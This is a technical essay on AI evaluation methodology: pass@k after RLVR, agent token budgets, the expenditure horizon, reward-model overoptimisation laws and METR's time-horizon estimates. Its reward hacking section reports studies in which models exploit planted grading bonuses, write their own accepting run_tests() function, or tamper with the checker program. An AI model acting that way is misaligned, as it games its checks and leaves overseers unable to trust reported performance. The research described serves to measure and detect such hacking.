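One objection is that large k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as a success only if its reasoning is also correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model led its base model at every k tested up to 1,024. But guessing can't fully explain the crossings, because Yue and colleagues found similar ones in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. They also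 read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and in five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was valid.

Another objection is that training stopped too early. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the developers of the ProRL model argue that longer training on new kinds of task lets models discover new solutions. More training on the same problems doesn't seem to be enough. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a model for 20 passes over one set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

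The same experiment also produced evidence of new ability. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chen and colleagues point out that a problem solved once in eight training attempts probably has a pass@256 of nearly 100% already, so further training on it can't raise that figure. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard tests. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a compatible result from a controlled setting, where pass@128 rose above the base model's only for tasks that earlier training had covered little and that were at the edge of the model's competence.

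Some reported crossings between pass@k curves may not be real. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) required the trained model to be clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one, judged with a confidence band that covers the whole curve. Only one of nine public models tested at the usual token limits met this standard, and only narrowly. Testing more problems improved precision far more than making more attempts at each problem.

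The token limit alone could determine whether the base model overtook the trained one as attempts increased. For DeepScaleR, Yang found no crossing at a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, an apparent but statistically unsupported one at 16,000, and a supported one at 32,000. The base model writes longer answers, and at the lowest limit it ran out of tokens in 30.6% of attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained model. With the 32,000 limit and 1,060 new problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR and ProRL, fell behind their base models somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no statistically supported loss at up to 128 attempts.

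Training could affect equally hard problems in opposite ways. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. Hard problems became easier on average, but the trained models kept giving the same wrong answer to 2–3% of the problems that the base could solve, and these problems caused the drop in scores at large k.

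Evidence as of late 2026 suggests that RLVR mostly makes models more reliable at things they could already do sometimes. Shan Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting versions and split each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the token limit, answering correctly once finished, and solving problems the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part never added more than 2.1 points. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%, but the starting models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens.

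We don't yet know whether a base model must eventually overtake the trained model. Liu proved that it must if each solution strategy is the only route to some problems and the hardest problems depend on strategies that do worse than average overall. Real training may not meet these conditions. These experiments also used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest companies' training runs. Anyone claiming that training "improved reasoning" should at least report k and the token limit, since changing either can change which model scores higher.

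### How agents' scores rise with token budgets

For agents, the budget is usually a limit on the tokens spent per task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised this limit well above its usual level on seven benchmarks. The table shows the average gain across six models on five of these benchmarks. The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget to make the rows comparable.

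| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
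| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the budget limit. The trend looks almost flat because the budget grew by only 37%. HealthBench scores were flat, at least with this method. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

McFadyen and colleagues measure whether a curve is still rising by its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

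g = [score at the limit − score at half the limit] / log₁₀ 2.

If an agent scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million, g is the 3-point gain divided by log₁₀ 2 (0.301), or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. They count growth as weak if g is below 1, which means a gain of less than 0.3 points in the last doubling. In a test with 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.3 points is only one or two of the 500 runs, so a report should give the value of g as well as whether growth counts as weak.

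Scores also depend on the rules for submitting answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agents submit repeatedly added 25.2 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. In both cases a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent later replaced it. These curves therefore resemble pass@k, and someone who uses only the agent's final answer may get lower accuracy.

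A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra budget.

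UK AISI wrote earlier in 2026 that, until recently, extra budget rarely changed results because many models soon stalled. A test that keeps an old, low limit to keep scores comparable may now understate both the newest model's capability and the progress since the previous model. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound on capability, which matters most when the score supports a safety claim.

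Testers can save money by recording the score at several points in one long run. METR's review of metrics warns that these scores may not match those from separate runs with different limits, because an agent told it has a week may plan differently from one told it has a day. Testers should report which method they used and whether they told the agent its budget.

### The expenditure horizon

A budget curve is easier to interpret beside a human curve. In its comparison of agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, described earlier, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement. Above that budget, people achieve the same improvement for less money.

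Suppose an agent speeds up a program by 1% for $500 and then makes no further progress, while people need $2,500 for each 1%. The expenditure horizon is $2,500, because people match the agent's result at that level of spending. But a company should stop paying for the agent at $500 and spend the rest of its budget on people. It saves $2,000 on the first 1%, which is less than a reader might infer from the horizon.

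On NanoGPT, the horizons that METR estimated depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. The middle row uses its main assumption:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The order of the two models reverses in the first row. The $14,400 figure is well above the roughly $10,000 budget for each run, so it probably depends on extrapolating the agent's curve. The quality of the improvements is also uncertain, since the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

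Agents can be cheap on other tasks despite their low horizons on this problem. Redwood Research's blog estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost. Those tasks have a definite end, whereas NanoGPT contestants have already made the easy improvements and each new one is hard to find. The horizons are also out of date because, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out, METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models on a related contest, Fable 5 and Opus 5 took the first two places and Opus 4.8 came fifth. If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value. METR suggests that testers can then compare what each side spends to reach a fixed score.

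### Unequal settings: the Grok 3 launch chart

In February 2025, xAI launched its Grok 3 models with a chart of scores on AIME 2025. The highest were 93.3 for Grok 3 and 90.8 for Grok 3 mini. Data Phoenix (2025) reported that both scores came from majority votes over 64 attempts, and that Grok 3 scored 77.3 without the vote. OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out the 64-attempt score of their own model, o3-mini-high. According to Tech Edition, both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high on first attempts.

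Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had used OpenAI's own method, LatestLY reported. Tech Edition notes that OpenAI's earlier charts had mostly compared its own models with one another. The precedent doesn't make xAI's comparison fair, because voting had added 16 points to Grok 3's score, more than enough to change the ranking, and readers couldn't tell how much it would have added to the rival's. An independent researcher later compiled a chart that showed nearly every model's score with 64 votes. xAI could have avoided the dispute by showing every model at both settings or comparing only first attempts.

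### What to plot

Evaluators should also plot how scores change with attempts, tokens and money, mark the budget they expect in actual use, and state whether the score was still rising at the last point. When a plot compares systems, each should have a curve over the same range, with the same method of choosing the final answer. If evaluators can test only one setting, they should test the one users will have and state in the caption that the rest of the curve is unknown.

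For an invented coding agent, the caption might read: "The curve shows the share of 400 tasks solved, with one run per task, only the final submission counted, and no feedback on correctness. The agent solved 52% at customers' default limit of 1 million tokens (dashed line) and 63% at 10 million, the largest limit tested. The score rose 3 points between 5 million and 10 million tokens and was still rising."

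## Reward curves that stop before true performance falls

The pass@k curves in the previous section can level off but never fall, because an extra attempt can't undo a success. But when a reward is overoptimised, real quality peaks and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, and a plot that stops before the peak gives no sign of the fall.

The proxy reward often comes from a reward model, a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. To find where the proxy goes wrong, researchers need a second score, called the gold reward, that represents what people really want and that training does not directly optimize.

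*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small reward model picked the best of ten answers, it chose "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. When it picked from 100 answers, it chose a description of a tornado, and the proxy reward rose to 0.90 while the gold reward fell to −0.34. Results for a single question are noisy (with 30,000 answers, the gold reward was back up to 0.55), but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve.

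### Best-of-n selection and KL divergence

Picking the answer with the highest proxy reward out of n is called best-of-n selection. Unlike reinforcement learning, it leaves the model unchanged. For both methods, researchers measure how far the answers have moved from those of the starting model by the KL divergence,

KL = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))].

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after training or selection, and E is the average over answers drawn from π. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model used to give some answer one time in 100 and now always gives it, the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

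For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be an answer's rank by proxy reward among all the answers the model might give, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank of a random answer is uniform, with density 1, while the highest of n ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Under that density the average of log u is −1/n, so the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.4 nats for best-of-10 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000. At large n, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

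### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Measuring a whole curve with human judges would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards during optimisation. They set the starting model's average reward to 0 and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of 1.

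In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so their gold reward fell later.

Two effects could produce these shapes. Choosing answers with high proxy scores also means choosing some whose scores are too high by luck, so the gold reward grows more slowly than the proxy. But if the gold reward is normally distributed and the luck is independent, normally distributed noise added to it, this effect can't make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would keep rewarding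 length even after extra length stopped helping.

The best-of-n law also held outside the range on which it was chosen. The researchers chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold reward well when they then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold near the start of training. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried either fitted and extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

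Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach peak true performance and to decline from it, so KL divergence isn't a common scale for the two methods. A statement such as "safe up to 6 nats" therefore needs to specify the method.

### Where the peak and the zero lie

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the reward is α²/(4β). The reward returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the d at the peak and, since KL = d², 4 times the KL.

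For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is e (about 2.72) times the d at the peak and e² (about 7.4) times the KL there.

Both laws lose their constants if the distance d is divided by its value at the peak. Calling this ratio x, the gold reward as a fraction of its peak is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. Halfway to the peak, the reward is still rising and has reached 75% of its maximum for best-of-n and 85% for reinforcement learning. At twice the peak's distance, best-of-n has lost the whole gain and reinforcement learning has lost 39% of it.

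In the runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On that pattern, a model whose true performance peaks at step 1,000 would be no better than the starting model by about step 2,700.

### A plot that ends at d = 1

Suppose a company uses best-of-n with a reward model for which α = 1 and β = 0.25. The true gold reward is then d − 0.25d². The company tests up to best-of-6, where d is about 1, and sees the reward climb to 0.75. An analyst fits a curve that levels off, 1.65(1 − e^(−d/1.65)), and uses it to estimate the reward at larger n.

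| d | KL (nats) | n (approximate) | True gold reward | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.50 |

Up to d = 1, the two curves differ by at most about 0.007 standard deviations of the gold reward. The company would need about 80,000 independent measurements to reduce the standard error to half that gap. Yet at d = 4, the fitted curve gives a reward of 1.50, while the true reward is zero.

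The analyst could misplace the peak even with the right formula. Suppose the analyst fits α and β in the true law to two measurements, at d = 0.5 and d = 1, and each is off by 0.02. The fitted peak is at best-of-430,000 if the first measurement is too low and the second too high, and at best-of-24 if the errors are reversed. The estimates vary this much because the position of the peak depends on how sharply the curve bends, and there is little bend to measure in the first quarter of the range.

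Almost no one could generate the 24 million answers per question that the last row of the table requires, but the peak at 147 answers is within practical reach. A company that moved from best-of-100 to best-of-10,000 because of the fitted curve would pay 100 times as much for worse answers. Reinforcement learning can cover large distances with much less computation, because it doesn't have to generate a new pool of answers for every question a user asks.

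### The same hump without a reward model

Direct alignment methods skip the reward model and adjust a language model so that, for each pair in the preference data, the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimisation still occurs, even without a separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the summaries beat the human-written ones.

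The win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. The smallest model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. The largest was less prone to it and showed little or none with IPO. In the runs with the loosest limits on KL, the win rate peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data. A developer who first measured quality at the end of the pass would have seen only the decline. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was strongly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics would not have revealed the problem.

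Gao's law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The two fitted curves return to zero at 7.4 and 4 times the KL at their peaks, respectively, so the data establish that there is a peak, but it is uncertain how fast the win rate falls after it.

### The safe range depends on the preference data

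A peak measured with one reward model doesn't carry over to another trained on less data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. They treat optimisation as picking one item from a long list whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The only guide is a set of M comparisons between pairs. For a KL budget of K, they prove that the gain over the starting model is at most

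σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of the list that is relevant to a given prompt.

The KL budget K and the number of comparisons M limit the gain separately. A small KL budget prevents the model from concentrating on the best items, even if it can identify them accurately. M comparisons cover at most 2M items, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows only like σ√(2 log m). The gain therefore scales roughly as √min(log M, K), and the KL budget should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the gain unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

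For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1 when n is large, so ten times as many comparisons support roughly ten times as large an n. A reward plot should therefore state M, although the formula doesn't give the safe n, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward at any n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57.1%. The difference between the first two was not significant. The square root fit significantly better than log M only for the two larger proxies. If both fits were extended to 30 million comparisons, their predicted gains over the smallest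 dataset would differ by only about 10%, so the choice between them has little practical effect.

The experiment itself has a limited range, because a best-of-8,192 search covers about 8 nats and would not show a peak beyond that. Aouad and colleagues also list human preferences and actual policy training as future work. Their second optimisation method reweighted a fixed pool of answers, which imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning without training a model.

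Collecting new comparisons during training should also move the peak. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of retraining the reward model at k evenly spaced stages, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances d add up. The gold reward at distance d is then higher by βd log k, and the peak is k times as far out. They expected this result to fail once the stages became too short.

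### When reward hacking begins

In many training runs, the model learns to exploit a flaw in the scoring and does so more and more often, so the gold reward doesn't rise and fall in a smooth hump. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking, and the step at which it becomes common is the onset.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies the onset of reward hacking by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. A language model graded answers against a written list of criteria, and a second judge added 0.5 points whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. The sum was the training reward, and the grade without the bonus served as an independent measure. The researchers ran eight settings, combining four kinds of bonus with two sets of tasks, one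 on following instructions and one on health.

Hacking began in six of the eight settings, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. Typically, the reward with the bonus kept climbing while the grade without it stalled or fell. A plot of the first 60 steps would have shown nothing wrong in any setting. The remaining two settings showed no hacking before training ended, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model needed more steps to discover those bonuses.

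The damage also appeared on an outside test. Training on health questions without a planted bonus raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a planted bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

The reported onset depends on how it is defined. Wang and colleagues required both a gap between the two rewards and a minimum share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most common result with the full range. In the instruction-following tasks, the onset was step 116 when the bonus rewarded particular words, with a range of 115 to 161. For a formatting bonus, it was step 301, but the range extended to 443 because the model adopted the formatting gradually. Marking each onset with a single vertical line on the plot would hide this difference in range.

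Repeating a run can also change the onset. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. In one set, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show the function, so a model could write its own version that accepted anything. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. It varied between repeated runs with the same settings, and also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

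How often a model hacks before training is a poor guide to the onset. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that hacking depends on the dynamics of training as well as on flaws in the reward. Results from Deng and colleagues support this: some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the onset. To predict the onset, they built a simulator that tracks the probability of correct answers and hacks for each problem. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the median onset for eight new training set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. They also used the simulator to choose problem orders, which delayed the onset in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

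The simulator has to learn from runs in the same environment, with the same pool of problems and a known list of hacks, so it can't predict hacks that nobody has labelled. Estimating the rate of rare hacks directly from an early model is also hard. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried importance sampling, which draws rare behaviour more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

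Hacking is not inevitable, either. In another project, EleutherAI tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. True performance may never fall in any run that the developer can afford, so a report shouldn't predict a fall merely because it happened in other runs.

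### Predicting the end of a run from its beginning

Developers extrapolate reward curves because long runs are expensive. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped formula for the share of problems a model solves after training with an amount of computing C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting level, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness. The researchers developed a training method, ScaleRL, and used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), then continued training to 100,000, and the later scores closely followed the prediction. Across three smaller runs, the estimates of A varied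 by at most 0.015, so the researchers suggest a margin of 0.02.

The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. Fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours, the S-curve put the ceiling at 0.645, and the real run levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for the earlier stage of training on text, put it at 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but left the S-curve's at 0.645.

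The prediction was also easier than the doubled budget suggests. With the fitted values for this run (C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours and B of 1.70), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The test confirmed that a nearly level curve would continue to level off. It would have been harder if the fit had ended at 10,000 GPU-hours, before the model had made half of its gain.

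A fit of this kind can't predict a fall, because the formula always rises when A is above R₀. Some of the other training methods did fail, including one modelled on DeepSeek's that became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues found that the share of answers hitting the length limit was a useful warning sign. Once it reached 10–15%, performance typically got worse and didn't recover by itself. The fitted scores came from held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, and in runs with small batches, those scores kept improving after results on other tests had stalled.

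Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. They trained one model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code, fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps the two formulas were often almost impossible to tell apart, and both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated it. Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but less so for coding and planning. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas closely approximate the true curve over a short enough stretch,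 so a good fit over such a stretch is not evidence for either formula.

### What a reward plot should include

A reward plot should show the proxy and an independent measure of performance on the same horizontal axis and, if resources allow, continue past the point where measured performance starts to fall. One lower point after the peak could be noise, so the drop should be larger than the measurement error and, in reinforcement learning, appear in more than one run.

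For best-of-n, extending the range is fairly cheap, because one pool of N answers to each prompt gives the curve for every n up to N. Sort the pool by proxy reward, from lowest to highest. The answer in place i wins in a share

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

of all possible groups of n, where C again counts combinations. The best-of-n gold reward is the average of the gold rewards, weighted by these shares. In the invented example, a pool of 1,000 answers per prompt would extend the plot from d = 1 to d = 2.4, well past the peak at 2. If people provide the independent measure, they can rate only the winners at a few values of n.

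For reinforcement learning, the developer can save the model at regular intervals, measure each saved version, and let one run continue past the planned stopping point. If that costs too much at full size, the developer can train a smaller model to check whether the reward has a flaw that models tend to learn to exploit, though this won't show exactly when the larger model will start exploiting it.

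When the plot has to end early, the caption should state that the independent measure had not peaked. The caption for the example might read: "Gold reward was still rising at n = 6, the largest value tested. We do not know where it peaks. The reward model was trained on 20,000 comparisons." If the caption gives a predicted final level, it should name the formula used, state where the fitted data end, and give the prediction from at least one other formula that fits about as well. A plot of the proxy alone shows only that training raised the proxy.

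### Objections to gold rewards and to long plots

A gold reward model is a stand-in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture the difference between the gold model's labels and what people want. Their gold and proxy models were also the same type, so they may make the same mistakes. If both score bad answers too highly, the gold reward can keep rising while real quality falls, and the true peak comes earlier than the plotted one. A fall in the gold reward is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a steady rise is of safety.

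Some tasks let researchers measure true performance directly, without a stand-in. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026), the model solves an arithmetic puzzle but can also tamper with the program that checks the solution. The proxy reward is whether the check passes, and the true reward is whether the arithmetic is right, which a computer can verify exactly. Khalifa and colleagues found that if as little as 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training contained such tampering, the model learned it, and reinforcement learning later amplified it. Exact measurement is possible only where correctness is clearly defined, so it can't replace human judgement of essays or medical advice. A practical compromise is to use several independent measures with different weaknesses, such as a reward model from another family, a benchmark, and a small number of human ratings near the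 suspected peak.

The fitted laws may also not apply to current systems. Gao and colleagues expected their models to be too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the laws could break down for models that can. The shape of their curves is useful for showing what a short plot can leave out, but their values of α and β aren't a sound basis for setting a limit for a model trained in 2026.

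Another objection is that developers stop training before the fall, so the far part of the curve describes models that nobody will use. This is partly true. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. The model stopped at an earlier point on the curve, but the penalty didn't raise the curve. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. For a released model, measuring that version carefully matters more than predicting the performance of one trained for three times as long.

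But the developer needs the independent measure to know where to stop, because the proxy is still rising at that point. A stopping point taken from one run may also be wrong for the next, since true performance began to fall at different points in repeated runs. Customers may also optimise further after release. If a customer generates 1,000 answers from the released model and keeps the one that the same reward model scores highest, the customer moves further along the curve, past the point where the developer stopped.

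## Estimating ability near the hardest tasks in a test

A developer can extend a reward curve by training longer or drawing more samples, but a tester whose AI system already solves most of the hardest tasks can't extend the test until someone writes harder ones. Researchers call such a test saturated. The tester can still estimate each new model's ability, but the estimate depends less on the model's results and more on the curve the tester fits to them.

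METR faced this problem in 2026 with its time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It published its method, its data and an account of its mistakes, so outsiders can see how much each choice affected the results.

### From task results to a time horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it relies mainly on expert estimates. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

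For each agent, METR fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. In terms of odds, the formula is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. If β is 0.5, the task has to be four times as long to halve them.

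The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks form families, and each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The horizon for any other success rate follows from the same two numbers:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80% success, this is h(1/4)^(1/β). An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1, but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore calculated from h and β rather than measured separately. In an earlier note on the limits of its method, METR pointed out that improving on very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes shallower. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of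 them faulty.

METR calculates the horizon's margin of error with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws tasks within families and attempts within tasks in the same way. It refits the curve to each sample and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. The interval estimates how much the horizon would change with another set of similar tasks. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or the possibility that the formula is wrong.

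When a test has few hard tasks, the upper end of the interval is the least reliable part. Suppose an agent's only failures on long tasks come from three of about 80 families. A bootstrap sample misses all three with probability (77/80)⁸⁰, or about 5%. Those samples contain no failures on long tasks to lower the curve. Only 2.5% of samples lie above the interval's upper end, so the samples that miss all three families largely determine where it falls.

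### Opus 4.6 and the end of the suite

METR anticipated the problem, and in January its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this cut the upper end of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated.

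The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, since none exceeds 30 hours.

In March, METR recalculated this estimate from the same runs in several ways, changing only the analysis or the choice of tasks.

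| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes treated as successes | about 9 h |
| One value of β for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results gave a lower 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. A steep curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve was shallow, and a shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. After METR changed these failures to successes, the fitted curve was steeper. The 50% horizon fell by a quarter, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours.

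Curve A (h = 12 hours, β = 0.58) and curve B (h = 9 hours, β = 0.95) roughly match these fits.

| Task length | Success on curve A | Success on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 65% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours (end of the suite) | 37% | 24% |
| 100 hours | 23% | 9% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 18% | 6% |

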